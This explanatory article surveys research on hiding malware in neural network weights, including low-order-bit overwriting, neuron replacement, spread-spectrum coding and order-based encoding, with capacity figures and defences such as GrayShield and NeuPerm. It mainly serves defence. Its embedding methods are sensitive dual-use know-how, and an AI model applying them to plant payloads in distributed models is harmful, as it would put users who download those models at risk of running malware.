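# Malware Hidden in Neural Network Weights

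## How weights can store a program, and what it needs to run

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are learned in training. An image classifier may have a few million weights, and a large language model may have many billions. Training a large model from scratch costs too much for most developers, so they download trained weights from public repositories such as Hugging Face, often from publishers they know nothing about.

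Someone can hide malicious software in a neural network by altering the numbers that serve as its weights. The altered file still works as a model, with nearly the same accuracy, but it also holds an unrelated program, called the payload. Researchers have built such files in the laboratory since 2020. Real attackers have mostly used a simpler method. *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models* (Wood and Stringer, 2026) notes that they have typically put their payloads in code and data distributed with the weights.

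### Spare room in a 32-bit number

Much of this research concerns weights in the standard 32-bit floating-point format, which is a binary form of scientific notation. Foundjem, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *GrayShield*, give the layout: one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the mantissa. The exponent fixes the scale of the number as a power of two, and the mantissa fills in the digits at that scale. If *e* is the exponent and *m* is the mantissa read as a whole number, an ordinary weight equals

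± (1 + *m* / 2²³) × 2ᵉ

A weight of 0.02 equals 1.28 × 2⁻⁶. If someone keeps its sign, exponent and first seven mantissa bits and overwrites the other 16 bits with arbitrary data, the new weight will always lie between 0.01990 and 0.02002.

A similar limit holds for every ordinary weight. The last 16 mantissa bits together contribute less than 2¹⁶/2²³, or 1/128, of the power of two that sets the scale, and the weight is never smaller than that power of two. Replacing these bits therefore changes the weight by less than 0.8%, and by about 0.2% on average if the new bits look random. The last bits of a number, which change its value least, are called its low-order bits. A single bit near the start can change the value far more. Flipping the first exponent bit of 0.02, for example, multiplies it by 2¹²⁸, a number with 39 digits.

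ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, has 25,557,032 weights, according to the documentation of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. A payload that used two bytes (16 bits) of each weight would total about 51 million bytes, or half the size of the model. Its embedding rate, the size of the payload divided by the size of the model file, would be 50%. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *StegoNet*, measured how many bits of each ResNet-50 weight they could give up without losing accuracy, and also found that the limit was 16. They put most realistic malware at around 100 kilobytes, about one five-hundredth of what this mid-sized network could hold.

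A network can still work with data hidden in its weights mainly because it doesn't need all the precision they are stored with. Quantization, which compresses a model by storing each weight in fewer bits, relies on the same spare precision. PyTorch offers a quantized ResNet-50 that takes up about one byte per weight. By PyTorch's figures, it correctly classifies 80.3% of the images in a standard test, compared with 80.9% for the 32-bit version, whose file is four times the size. *Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models* (2023) concludes that any format that uses a relatively large number of bits per weight has room for hidden data.

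Only a limited number of bits can be overwritten before the weights change substantially. When Foundjem and colleagues overwrote more and more low-order bits in four language and vision models, the weights as a whole changed little up to 16 bits, then drifted quickly. Capacity also depends on the number format. Many large language models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format that amounts to a 32-bit number cut off after its seventh mantissa bit. Such a file lacks the 16 bits overwritten in the example above, so capacity estimates from 32-bit models do not apply to it.

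### From pictures to weights

Steganography is hiding data inside other data so that nobody notices it. Encryption makes a message unreadable but doesn't hide that it exists. Stegomalware is malicious software hidden by steganography. Chaganti, Ravi and colleagues (2021) reviewed its history in *Stegomalware* and found that attackers have mostly hidden it in pictures. In one case, attackers hid source code of the LokiBot malware in a PNG image to get it past email security tools.

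Attackers usually hide data in pictures by the method described above for weights. Wang, Liu and Cui (2021) explain in *EvilModel* that each pixel of a grayscale image is a number from 0 to 255, and changing its last bit shifts the brightness by a single step, too little for the eye to notice. At one bit per pixel, an image of 1600 by 800 pixels holds only 160 kilobytes. That is enough for a small program, but ResNet-50 can hold about 320 times as much.

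The idea of hiding data in a model is older than the research on hiding malware there. *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) describes a way to steal data from a company that trains a model on private records using an outside supplier's code. The supplier cannot watch the training, and the code cannot send anything out, but it can hide the records in the model's weights, which the company later publishes.

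Song and colleagues tested this by compressing and encrypting part of the training data and writing it into the low-order bits. For most of their datasets, using fewer than 20 of each weight's 32 bits did not reduce accuracy. A text classifier with 2.6 million weights stored 57 megabits, about 7 megabytes, which was 70% of its training set. They built two versions of this classifier, and the accuracy of each changed by at most 0.11 percentage points. They also encoded data in the signs of the weights by adding a penalty during training for every sign that did not match the data. This method stored only one bit per weight, and some of the bits were wrong.

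Stegomalware hides a payload in a model's weights, so that it arrives with the model. StegoNet in 2020 and EvilModel in 2021 did this with real malware, and both used more than the weights' low-order bits. An attacker can also replace whole weights that contribute little to the model's output. MaleficNet, a 2022 method, uses spread-spectrum coding, which stores each bit as a faint pattern across many weights, so that the payload survives damage to some of them.

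An attacker can also store data in the order of the weights, without changing their values. This works because of permutation symmetry, which means that if someone moves an internal unit to a new position, along with all its incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes the same thing as before. Wood and Stringer treat the chosen order as a message. A table of weights with *n* distinct rows has *n*! possible orders (*n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1), so the order can carry log₂ *n*! bits, rounded down. For 26 rows that is 88 bits. For 4,096 rows it is about 43,000 bits, or 5.4 kilobytes, and a large model has many such tables. In exact arithmetic, reordering does not change the model's output, but in practice rounding errors cause small differences. A defender can use the same symmetry to scramble whatever data the weights held, by shuffling the units at random.

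### A stored payload does nothing by itself

The attacker in the 2017 scenario needed only a copy of the published model and could read the bits on a private machine. A malicious program, however, has to run on the victim's computer, and normal use of a model doesn't make that happen. When a network processes a picture or a sentence, the computer multiplies and adds the weights as numbers and never executes them as instructions. Someone could download a model with a payload in its weights and use it for years without the payload ever running.

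A payload hidden in weights does no harm until other code extracts it and runs it. Wang and colleagues assume that a separate program, which they call the receiver, is already on the target device to do this. They list as a strength that their method exploits no other weakness in the system, but that is true only because they assume the receiver is already there. An attacker must first break in to install the receiver, and hiding the payload in the weights doesn't help with that.

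The other possibility is code that runs while the model loads. Deserialization means rebuilding a model in memory from a saved file, and in some formats that file can contain commands that the computer carries out in the process. The best-known example is Python's general-purpose pickle format. MITRE D3FEND's *Embed Malware*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack and defence techniques, calls pickle files unsafe to deserialize for this reason. A related entry, MITRE D3FEND's *AI Artifacts*, adds scripts and notebooks bundled with a model. Some loading software also has a setting that lets the publisher's own Python code run on the user's machine. Newer file formats and stricter defaults have restricted these routes. The malicious model that Liu and colleagues describe as self-contained depended on such a route, because the code that extracted and started the payload was in the model package,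 next to the weights.

An attacker who can already run code on the victim's machine could put the whole malicious program in that code, or have the code download it from the internet, so hiding anything in the weights may seem unnecessary.

Researchers say that storing malware in weights helps conceal it. In Wood and Stringer's design, the loading code contains only numerical table operations common in machine-learning software, and none of the malware's own bytes. A scanner that looks for known malware therefore finds nothing to match. Because the payload is already in the file, the attack also needs no download, which matters if the victim's machine is cut off from the internet. The method offers real advantages in hiding and size, but the attacker still has to get access some other way. A defender who stops unknown code from running when the file loads also blocks this route to the payload,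 without having to find it.

### Four threats that are easy to confuse

Discussions of "malicious models" often group together attacks that have little in common technically, even though the differences affect what to check. MITRE D3FEND's *Manipulate AI Model*, for instance, covers both changes to a model's behaviour and malware that runs when the model is loaded.

| Threat | What the attacker alters | What sets off the harm | Effect on the model's answers |
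|---|---|---|---|
| Payload in the weights | The values or the order of the weights | Other code reads the payload out and starts it | Little or none |
| Backdoor in the model's behaviour | The weights, often by way of poisoned training data | An input contains the attacker's trigger | Wrong answers when the trigger is present, normal answers otherwise |
| Malicious code in the model file | Commands stored beside the weights | Someone loads the file with software that obeys them | Often none |
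| Data appended to the file | Bytes after the last weight | Other code reads the data out and starts it | None |

A payload is most easily confused with a backdoor, since both are stored in the weights and both can leave accuracy on ordinary inputs intact. A backdoor is a behavior the network has learned, such as misclassifying any picture that contains a certain pattern. It does harm through the model's answers, so it needs no extraction and works however safely the user loads the file. A payload targets the computer instead, and affects the model's answers only through the slight loss of precision.

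A cruder method is to append data to the model file. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, describes a case in GGUF, a common format for running language models on one's own computer. The start of a GGUF file lists the location of each block of weights, and loaders read only those blocks. An attacker had put a Windows program after the last one. The weights are unchanged, though press reports may well describe such a file, correctly, as malware hidden in a model. A defender can remove the extra bytes without changing the model. Removing a payload stored in the weights themselves requires sanitization, which means altering the weights enough to destroy the payload while keeping the model useful.

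*Model X-Ray* (2024) treats steganography and deserialization attacks as separate threats that an attacker may use together, and most of the complete attacks that researchers have proposed combine the two.

### The usual threat model

Most papers in this field share a threat model, which is a statement of who attacks whom and by what means. The attacker is an unknown publisher who uploads a model to a public repository. Wood and Stringer note that unofficial publishers are common there and that the malicious ones look much like the rest. The attacker may present the model as an adapted version of a well-known one, or imitate a trusted organisation. The attacker has no access to the user's machine after the upload.

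The target is a user who downloads the model and runs it. Liu and colleagues assume that this user has a firewall and anti-malware software but no expertise in machine learning, and judges the model mainly by its accuracy. Testing accuracy won't reveal the malware, because the attacker will have run the same test before publishing the model. Wood and Stringer don't assume that the user lacks expertise, arguing that specialists also download strangers' models.

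They assume that the user runs the model as it comes, without quantization or fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, and it changes some or all of the weights, so it might spoil a payload. According to MITRE D3FEND's *Model*, organisations most commonly use open models as a base for fine-tuning. But a user has to load a model before fine-tuning it, and if the loading code extracts the payload, it does so before the weights change. Fine-tuning can then protect only the people who receive the model afterwards. It could help the first user if the attacker relies on a separate program that reads the weights later.

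## Experiments that hid payloads in weights

Most later work builds on StegoNet (2020), EvilModel (2021) and MaleficNet (2022). In each project, researchers put real malware into trained networks and checked whether the networks stayed accurate. Most of the tests used ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs that classifiers sort into 1,000 classes.

### Replacing bits and training around them

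For StegoNet, Liu and colleagues combined a range of image classifiers with 16 malware samples of 0.02 to 12.75 megabytes (MB) to make 836 altered models. The simplest of their four methods, which overwrites low-order bits, did not measurably harm ResNet-50. The clean network scored 75.2%, and with payloads of 0.36 to 12.75 MB it scored between 74.5% and 76.1%, within the one point either way that they allow for randomness in testing.

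Small networks lost much more accuracy. A 0.36 MB payload cut the accuracy of SqueezeNet, which has 1.24 million weights, from 57.5% to 0.7%. Liu and colleagues had estimated that GoogLeNet, a somewhat larger network, had 16 MB of free space, but a 12.75 MB payload cut its accuracy from 69.8% to 55.3%.

To fit more into small networks, they replaced every bit of some weights with payload, then trained the network further with those weights fixed so the other weights could compensate. SqueezeNet with 0.36 MB of payload now scored 56.8%. They put the method's limit at an embedding rate of about 15%. That seems too high, since MobileNet had already lost four points at 14%. With 3.35 MB of payload in its 4.2 MB file, MobileNet scored 0.7%.

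The remaining two methods search for matches. Value matching looks for weights whose digits already resemble a piece of the payload and overwrites those, so that each one changes little. With 2.3 MB hidden in MobileNet, accuracy was 49.3% with value matching and 6.1% with retraining, both too low for the model to be useful. Sign matching looks for weights whose plus and minus signs, read as bits, match the payload. Both methods need a list of which weights to read and in what order.

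Sign matching kept accuracy close to the original wherever the payload fitted, but this is not evidence that networks have spare capacity. Liu and colleagues describe the method as changing no weights, so everything specific to the payload must be in the list. Wang and colleagues consider it impractical because the list would be huge. The results are more useful for judging measurement noise. MobileNet's accuracy fell from 70.9% to 68.3% with its weights apparently unchanged, so the noise in these tests may be larger than one percentage point.

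### Overwriting whole neurons

Each internal unit of a network, or neuron, combines many inputs and has one weight for each. For EvilModel, Wang and colleagues overwrote all the incoming weights of selected neurons. The payload filled 24 of each weight's 32 bits, and the other eight kept the weight at a magnitude normal for the network. An overwritten weight keeps its sign and rough scale but almost nothing else the network had learned.

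In their best-known result, Wang and colleagues hid 36.9 MB of malware in a 178 MB AlexNet, an older image classifier, and its accuracy fell by at most one percentage point from 93.75%. They had trained the network on an easy task, sorting the grayscale pictures of clothing in Fashion-MNIST into only ten classes. The network also used batch normalization, which rescales a layer's outputs to a standard range, and they retrained it after inserting the payload.

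Without the retraining, the limit was 26.8 MB. A version without batch normalization could hold about 24 MB, and retraining hardly helped it. All these figures are for the last layer before the output. In the layer before that, replacing about 55 of the 4,096 neurons lowered the batch-normalized network's accuracy by a full point, so that layer had room for only about 1 MB.

On ImageNet, without retraining, only the largest networks kept their accuracy. VGG19 stayed at 74.2% with a 12.8 MB payload, but that payload was just 2% of its 548 MB file. The same payload reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8% to 60.3%, and a 7.1 MB payload reduced MobileNet's from 71.9% to 0.1%.

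In the follow-up paper, *EvilModel 2.0*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) overwrote only the last 16 bits of each weight they altered. They put 19.9 MB into ResNet-18, nearly half the size of its file, and accuracy moved from 69.76% to 69.71%. Writing the same payload at 24 bits per weight altered a third fewer weights, but accuracy fell to 37.6% if the remaining eight bits kept their original values and to 20.9% if they did not.

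SqueezeNet, whose accuracy had collapsed in the StegoNet tests, now held 2.3 MB with no loss of accuracy, at an embedding rate of 48.5%. The earlier collapse was probably due to how Liu and colleagues wrote the payload. They blamed low precision and a small number of weights, but their SqueezeNet file was 4.6 MB, or almost four bytes per weight, so it had room for the payload that broke it, which used only two or three bits per weight.

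### A faint signal across many weights

*Do You Trust Your Model?* (Hitaj, Pagnotta and colleagues, 2024) describes an extended version of MaleficNet, which spreads each bit of the payload over many weights. MaleficNet uses spread-spectrum coding, which engineers developed in the 1950s so that the military could hide radio transmissions in background noise.

Each payload bit has its own long, random-looking pattern of pluses and minuses. To store a 1, the method nudges a large group of weights very slightly up or down, following the pattern. To store a 0, it nudges them the opposite way. Someone who knows the pattern can read the bit by flipping the sign of each weight matched with a minus, then adding up the group. After the flips, the nudges all have the same sign, so their total grows in proportion to the number of weights. The learned weights bear no relation to the pattern and mostly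 cancel out, so their total grows only with the square root of that number. In a large enough group, the total of the nudges stands out, even though each nudge is much smaller than the weight it changes. Many bits can share a group because their patterns have little in common.

Some bits will still come out wrong, so MaleficNet adds an error-correcting code, which consists of extra bits calculated from the payload. These take up space, but they let whoever extracts the payload find and correct the errors, as long as there are not too many.

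The redundancy leaves much less room for the payload. VGG16, which has 134 million weights, fell from 73.37% to 71.72% accuracy on ImageNet when it carried 1.88 MB, the largest payload that Hitaj and colleagues tried. DenseNet, which has 7 million weights, fell from 62.13% to 52.36% with only 0.08 MB. With 0.09 MB it lost more than ten points, which they count as failure.

The 0.08 MB payload lowered DenseNet's performance by only 0.6 points when the network was trained just to tell cats from dogs. A small loss on an easy task, such as EvilModel's AlexNet result, therefore doesn't reliably predict how well a network will do on a harder one.

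They also tested Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion weights in a 16-bit format, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. A payload of 1.88 MB lowered its average score from 45.30% to 44.35%, but one of 0.08 MB raised it to 46.27%, so a change of one point in either direction probably means little. The larger payload was about 0.01% of the model's size, so the test shows that the method works in a 16-bit format but gives little idea of how much data a language model could hold.

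In federated learning, many participants train one shared model by sending in changes to its weights. In simulations, one malicious participant among 100 could plant a payload in the model in a single round.

More recent papers focus on language models. *MEASER* (2025) covers embedding malware in open-source models. Wood and Stringer hide data in the order of a model's units, which requires no retraining.

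### How many bits a weight can spare

Payload sizes are hard to compare between networks of different sizes, so the table shows each payload's size divided by the total number of weights in the network, including weights the researchers didn't change.

| Method and network | Payload | Payload bits per weight | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-order bits, SqueezeNet | 2.3 MB | 15.5 | 58.2%, 58.2% |
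| Whole neurons, ResNet-18 | 12.8 MB | 9.2 | 69.8%, 60.3% |
| Whole neurons, AlexNet (ten classes, retrained) | 36.9 MB | 6.6 | Loss of at most one point |
| Spread-spectrum, VGG16 | 1.88 MB | 0.11 | 73.4%, 71.7% |
| Spread-spectrum, DenseNet | 0.08 MB | 0.09 | 62.1%, 52.4% |

EvilModel stored 24 bits in each weight it overwrote. MaleficNet stored about one bit for every nine weights in VGG16, roughly 200 times less, but its payload can survive changes that would ruin payloads hidden by the other methods. ResNet-50 failed under MaleficNet with a 0.25 MB payload, although in *EvilModel 2.0* it held 19.9 MB in the low-order bits of its weights with no loss of accuracy.

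Some researchers have measured the limit for low-order bits directly, by overwriting more and more of them until accuracy drops. *Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models* reports such tests on three networks trained to sort malware into ten families, with the text of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* as the hidden data. At least 20 of the 32 bits in each weight could be overwritten in all three networks, and 24 in one of them, a transformer (the type of network behind today's language models). Accuracy collapsed soon after these points.

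A follow-up, *On the Steganographic Capacity of Selected Learning Models* (2023), covers ten models and reports that 19 to 27 bits of each weight could hold hidden data. This range excludes the weights that some models kept from earlier training on ImageNet. In InceptionV3, only 14 bits of each of those weights were usable, compared with 25 in the layers trained for the malware task.

In *Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks*, Mei and Stamp (2025) tested nine networks on ImageNet, setting each weight's low-order bits to zero instead of filling them with data. The networks could lose 18 to 24 bits per weight before accuracy fell by more than about 1%. At 24 bits, AlexNet kept only the sign of each weight and its size to within a factor of four. ResNet-50 could lose 19 bits, three more than Liu and colleagues found when they allowed no loss of accuracy. InceptionV3 could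 lose 20, compared with 14 in the earlier study. The two studies used different tasks and wrote different things into the bits, so a capacity figure for one trained network may not apply to another of the same design.

### Precision, idle neurons and noise

The low-order-bit experiments show that the weights have more digits than the network needs. This can be true even if the network needs every weight, so these experiments do not show that networks have many unused weights, although the results are often taken as proof of that.

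Mei and Stamp also pruned the same nine networks, removing the smallest weights altogether. ResNet-101 could do without 18 of the 32 bits in every weight, but only 27% of its weights. The share that could be pruned ranged from 27% to 61% across the nine networks, and VGG16, at 61%, lost nearly four percentage points of accuracy. Excess precision therefore provided more room for a payload, and did so more consistently, than unneeded weights.

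The AlexNet experiment in EvilModel is better evidence that some neurons have little effect. Wang and colleagues replaced half the neurons in the network's last hidden layer, and its accuracy was still 93.11% without any retraining. The replaced neurons were not necessarily idle, because several neurons may have much the same function, so that the network can lose some of them but not all. Replacing the whole layer reduced accuracy to about 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes.

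Good accuracy after retraining is even weaker evidence that the overwritten weights were unnecessary, because retraining lets the remaining weights compensate for them. To find out whether the overwritten weights had mattered, researchers must test the network before retraining it. In AlexNet, retraining raised the maximum payload from 26.8 to 36.9 MB. The neurons that held the extra 10 MB must have contributed something, since overwriting them without retraining pushed accuracy below the accepted limit.

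MaleficNet works mainly because networks tolerate small random changes to their weights. Overwriting low-order bits changes each weight only in proportion to its size, but MaleficNet's changes don't depend on the weight's size, so they can completely change a very small weight. The network can often still work because each neuron adds up many inputs, so random errors in the weights partly cancel. But Hitaj and colleagues point out that the "noise" hiding their signal is what the network has learned, so they cannot predict how large a payload a given network can hold before its accuracy drops.

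Compression removes much of the spare capacity that could hide a payload. The compressed AlexNet that Liu and colleagues tested had 7 million weights of about one byte each, compared with 61 million four-byte weights in the original. With so few bits in each weight, even the low-order bits matter. Replacing the last four bits of an 8-bit weight can move it by up to 15 of the 256 available steps. Hiding a 0.36 MB payload in the low-order bits reduced this network's accuracy from 57% to 31.2%.

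In two experiments on MobileNet, a small network, only the compressed version lost accuracy. Liu and colleagues used a version with 8-bit weights, and hiding a 0.36 MB payload in the low-order bits reduced its accuracy from 70.9% to 0.2%. *EvilModel 2.0* hid 5.35 MB in a version with 32-bit weights, which kept its accuracy of 71.9%.

All these studies judge the damage mainly by accuracy on a test set, which measures only how often the network's top answer is right. The network's behavior can change in other ways while its accuracy stays the same. When Wang and colleagues replaced one neuron in a small face-recognition network, its accuracy didn't change, but its confidence in its answer for one picture rose from 88.9% to 93.8%. Such a change could matter to anyone whose software acts only above a certain level of confidence.

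Gains and losses in different subjects can also offset each other in an average. With a 0.41 MB payload, Llama 2's average on MMLU rose from 45.30% to 45.67%. Its social sciences score rose by 1.3 points, but its humanities score fell by 1.1. The altered model must therefore have got some humanities questions wrong that the original got right.

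## Tests of detection and removal

Since testing a model's accuracy reveals so little, researchers have tried to detect payloads in other ways or to destroy them by changing the weights. So far, removal has worked much better than detection.

### Antivirus engines and image tools

Liu and colleagues ran six malware samples through 37 antivirus engines. Between 62% and 92% of the engines recognised each sample in its original form, and at most 14% did when it was hidden in a picture. When the samples were hidden in the low-order bits of SqueezeNet's weights, one engine flagged Bladabindi and one flagged Destover. Liu and colleagues think both were probably false alarms. No engine flagged the other four samples, or any sample hidden by sign matching. Wang and colleagues tested EvilModel on 58 engines, and Hitaj and colleagues tested MaleficNet on 32. Neither test produced any detections.

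The 58 clean results do not show that the payloads are undetectable, and they are hardly stronger evidence than one if no engine interprets weights. Antivirus engines mainly look for known malware, and in the SqueezeNet test each weight held only about one bit of the payload, so no byte of the malware appeared whole anywhere in the file. To find it, an engine would have to read the file as a table of weights, collect the altered bits and put them back together. Wood and Stringer know of no general-purpose scanner that could do the equivalent for their method.

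Steganalysis, the detection of hidden data, is a fairer test because it looks for statistical traces instead of known malware. Liu and colleagues tried five methods designed for pictures, treating the weights as pixels of a grayscale image. Most could detect a payload in the low-order bits of consecutive weights, though less reliably than in a picture. When the payload was scattered over randomly chosen weights, two of the five did little better than guessing.

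All five detectors performed close to chance on StegoNet's other methods: retraining around the payload, value matching and sign matching. Image steganalysis relies on regularities such as the similarity of neighbouring pixels, but neighbouring weights are much less alike. Sign matching leaves the weights unchanged, so they contain nothing to detect.

A defender could also compare a suspect model with a clean one. This works if the publisher claims to offer an exact copy of a well-known model, since any difference is then suspicious. It doesn't work if the publisher claims to have trained the model. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two clean runs on the same data produce different weights, with slightly different averages and spreads. A payload can have a much smaller effect than this normal variation. When Foundjem and colleagues overwrote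 16 bits per weight, the weights as a whole changed by no more than 0.07%.

### A detector trained on six models

*Model X-Ray* presents a detector that learns from a few examples to distinguish clean weights from altered ones, an approach called few-shot learning. The detector splits each 32-bit weight into four bytes and turns each byte into the brightness of one pixel. It then joins the four resulting pictures, one for each byte position, side by side and resizes them to a standard size.

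They then train an image network on groups of three pictures, two of one kind (clean or altered) and one of the other. The network converts each picture into a list of numbers, and training moves lists for the same kind closer together and lists for different kinds further apart. One way to classify a new model is to check whether its list is closer to the average for clean models or for altered ones.

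The detector needed at most six models for training, compared with about 40,000 in the developers' earlier work. The developers tested it on network designs that were not in its training data. It consistently detected payloads at embedding rates down to 25%, and in some cases 6%, while the earlier detector worked only at 50% or more. It also detected spread-spectrum payloads, although its training examples had payloads only in the low-order bits.

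These embedding rates are still far higher than an attacker would need. The developers filled the chosen bits of every weight, repeating the malware as needed, so a rate of 25% means eight altered bits in every weight and 6% means two. A 100-kilobyte program stored in the last eight bits of ResNet-50's weights would alter only 0.4% of the weights, for an embedding rate of about 0.1%. Such a small change might disappear when the picture is resized. Success at 25% therefore doesn't show that the detector would find a typical payload in a large model. The four-byte picture also works only for 32-bit weights, and many language models use 16 bits.

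False alarms matter too. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of clean models, scanning a million of them would produce 10,000 false alarms.

### Fine-tuning, pruning and quantization

A defender who sanitizes every downloaded model doesn't need to know which ones hold a payload. Some changes that users make for other reasons may also disable a payload. To test this, Liu and colleagues hid the 0.41 MB Kovter malware in AlexNet, fine-tuned the network and counted how many payload bits had flipped.

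| Layers fine-tuned | Low-order bits | Retraining around the payload | Value matching | Sign matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer only | 8.26% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fully connected layers | 43.8% | 36.4% | 8.6% | 0% |
| Whole network | 50.2% | 48.1% | 35.5% | 0% |

Even the 8.26% in the first row is about 270,000 wrong bits, enough to break almost any program without error correction. But Liu and colleagues note that people usually fine-tune only the output layer, and doing so left the payload intact with the other three methods. Sign matching survived every test because fine-tuning rarely changes a weight enough to flip its sign.

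Hitaj and colleagues designed MaleficNet to survive such changes, and reported that its payloads withstood fine-tuning and pruning. *Defending against Stegomalware in Deep Neural Networks with Permutation Symmetry* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) largely confirmed this on five sizes of ResNet trained to sort small pictures into ten classes. Further training for up to 50 passes through the data destroyed the payload in only one of 20 tests. Pruning half the weights never destroyed it. Pruning three quarters destroyed it in the three largest networks, but they lost more than a fifth of their accuracy. The payloads were at most 10 kilobytes, smaller than any of the StegoNet malware, and larger ones might be easier to destroy because fewer weights are available for each bit.

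Quantization is more promising. Foundjem and colleagues converted weights to 8 bits and back, and could no longer recover a payload hidden in the low-order bits. Hitaj and colleagues report that quantizing a model also destroys a MaleficNet payload, but Gilkarov and Dubin (2025), in *NeuPerm*, say this claim was made without proof. The payload might survive, because rounding errors may partly cancel across the many weights that store each bit.

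### Overwriting the low-order bits

Foundjem and colleagues released a sanitization method called GrayShield in October 2026. In their main tests, it overwrites the last 19 of the 23 mantissa bits in most of a transformer's weights. Each weight keeps its sign, exponent and first four mantissa bits, so it changes by less than 6.25%.

They prove that this erases any payload stored only in the overwritten bits. Let *P* be the payload and *G* the new bits, which the defender chooses without using *P*. Anyone who reads those positions now gets *G*, whatever the payload was, and so learns nothing about *P*. In information theory, this means that the mutual information between the payload and the extracted bits is zero:

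I(*P*; *G*) = 0

Error correction can't help, because it rebuilds a message from the parts that survive, and here none do.

The proof would also hold if the defender overwrote the bits with zeros. GrayShield instead uses a Gray code, a sequence of binary numbers in which each differs from the next by one bit. In the tests, the Gray code changed the overall distribution of the weights about 25 times less than repeating one fixed pattern.

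Foundjem and colleagues tested GrayShield with two malware samples and five ways of encoding them, some with repetition or error correction. After GrayShield ran, about 50% of the extracted bits matched the payload. Random coin flips would also match about half the bits, so this result doesn't mean that half the malware survived. A 0% match would be a failure, because an attacker could recover the whole payload by inverting every bit.

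An average of 50% correct bits could also arise if half the payload survived and the other half came out inverted, but the proof rules this out for GrayShield. By comparison, fine-tuning on 256 examples left about 55% of the bits correct, so some information about the payload remained.

GrayShield changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. On average accuracy rose by 0.1 points, but each test set had only 512 examples, so a single answer changed the score by 0.2 points. Tests this small could miss a slight loss, or one that affects only rare inputs. Foundjem and colleagues used a single random seed and four models with at most 125 million 32-bit weights each. The proof extends to 16-bit formats, but they have not measured GrayShield's effect on accuracy in those formats.

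The guarantee also covers only the bits that GrayShield targets. GrayShield does not change the weights' signs, and by default it skips the output layer and the embedding table, which turns pieces of text into lists of numbers. Foundjem and colleagues did not test it against MaleficNet, whose faint pattern is not confined to the low-order bits.

### Reordering the units

Reordering a network's units moves whole weights, so it can disrupt a payload in any of their bits. Consider a network with two tables of weights, W₁ and W₂, and a function σ that acts on each hidden unit separately. For an input *x*, its output is

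*y* = W₂ σ(W₁*x*)

Let P be a matrix that reorders the hidden units. Its transpose, Pᵀ, puts them back in their original order. If the defender replaces W₁ with PW₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ, the output becomes

W₂Pᵀ σ(PW₁*x*) = W₂PᵀP σ(W₁*x*) = W₂ σ(W₁*x*)

P can move outside σ because σ treats every unit in the same way, and then Pᵀ cancels it.

For example, suppose two hidden units have incoming weights of 2 and 3 and outgoing weights of 5 and 7. If the input is 1 and σ leaves positive numbers unchanged, the output is 2 × 5 + 3 × 7 = 31. Swapping the units gives 3 × 7 + 2 × 5, which is also 31. But the order of the weights in the file changes from 2, 3, 5, 7 to 3, 2, 7, 5, so a program that looks for the payload in fixed positions reads the wrong data. With MaleficNet, the pattern of pluses and minuses no longer lines up with the weights, so the tiny changes that stored each bit no longer add together.

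Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues used this idea in September 2025. They shuffled each layer and added a step that put its outputs back in order before the next layer. This destroyed the payload in all five ResNets without reducing accuracy, but the extra steps made the networks 26% to 48% slower.

NeuPerm, published a month later, avoids the delay by reordering the next layer to match, as in the equation. Gilkarov and Dubin applied it to 32 models with MaleficNet payloads, including nine versions of a small Llama language model. In every case, the payload's signal fell below the level needed for extraction. NeuPerm changed the accuracy of four clean image classifiers by at most 0.002 percentage points, while adding enough random noise to destroy the payload reduced the classifiers' accuracy to chance.

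NeuPerm moved only about 60% of the Llama model's weights, and Gilkarov and Dubin acknowledge that a payload hidden entirely in the rest could survive. In September 2026, Wood and Stringer tested this by hiding small payloads in one table of TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion weights. Against MaleficNet payloads, NeuPerm succeeded in 100% of trials in the feed-forward layers, 77% in the attention layers and 0% in the embedding table. Wood and Stringer's own method succeeded in every trial in all three places.

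The 0% was predictable, since NeuPerm doesn't change the embedding table. In the attention layers, it reorders large blocks of weights. TinyLlama has four such blocks per layer, and seven of their 24 possible orders leave at least two blocks in place. The test therefore shows where a small payload could survive NeuPerm, but not how often NeuPerm would fail against a payload spread across the whole model.

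Wood and Stringer closed these gaps by also reordering the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next. The order of this list is arbitrary as long as every layer uses the same one, and changing it moves weights throughout the model, including the embedding table. They used only reorderings that leave nothing in its original place. Their method removed every payload they hid in low-order bits or by sign matching. They expect it to work against the other StegoNet and EvilModel methods, which also need the data to stay in known positions, but did not test those.

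### Payloads stored in the order itself

The order of *n* units can itself hold log₂(*n*!) bits, and Wood and Stringer worked out what this adds up to in real models. Mistral 7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights, has 32 layers with 14,336 inner units each. The order of the units in one layer can hold 177,267 bits, or about 22 kilobytes. The order of the 4,096 numbers passed between layers can hold another 43,250 bits, which brings the total to

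32 × 177,267 + 43,250 = 5,715,794 bits

This is about 714 kilobytes, or roughly 0.005% of the model's size, but it would be enough for nine of the 16 malware samples in the StegoNet tests. Wood and Stringer filled the whole space with an animated picture and recovered it exactly. Sanitizing the model removed the picture. Detecting such a payload is difficult because the order of the units in a clean network is also arbitrary.

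To remove a message hidden in the order of the weights, the defender must reorder both the rows and the columns of the weight tables, because each can hold a separate message. Shuffling the columns leaves the same numbers in each row, so someone could still identify the rows and read the message in their order. Reordering only the list passed between layers would destroy the older kinds of payload, but it would leave intact the order of the inner units, which accounts for 99% of Mistral 7B's capacity.

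Reordering changes the model's answers slightly because of rounding errors. Wood and Stringer measured how often the original and reordered models produced the same next token (a word or part of a word) on 500 sentences. For Mistral 7B, they agreed 98.7% of the time, compared with 98.4% for a mild form of 8-bit quantization. For GPT-OSS 20B, a larger model, agreement fell to 97.1%. For TinyLlama, agreement was 98.8% with 16-bit arithmetic and 100.0% with 32-bit, which supports rounding as the cause.

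### Choosing a defence

No test has compared these defences on every hiding method, so some entries in this table are based on reasoning or on a single study.
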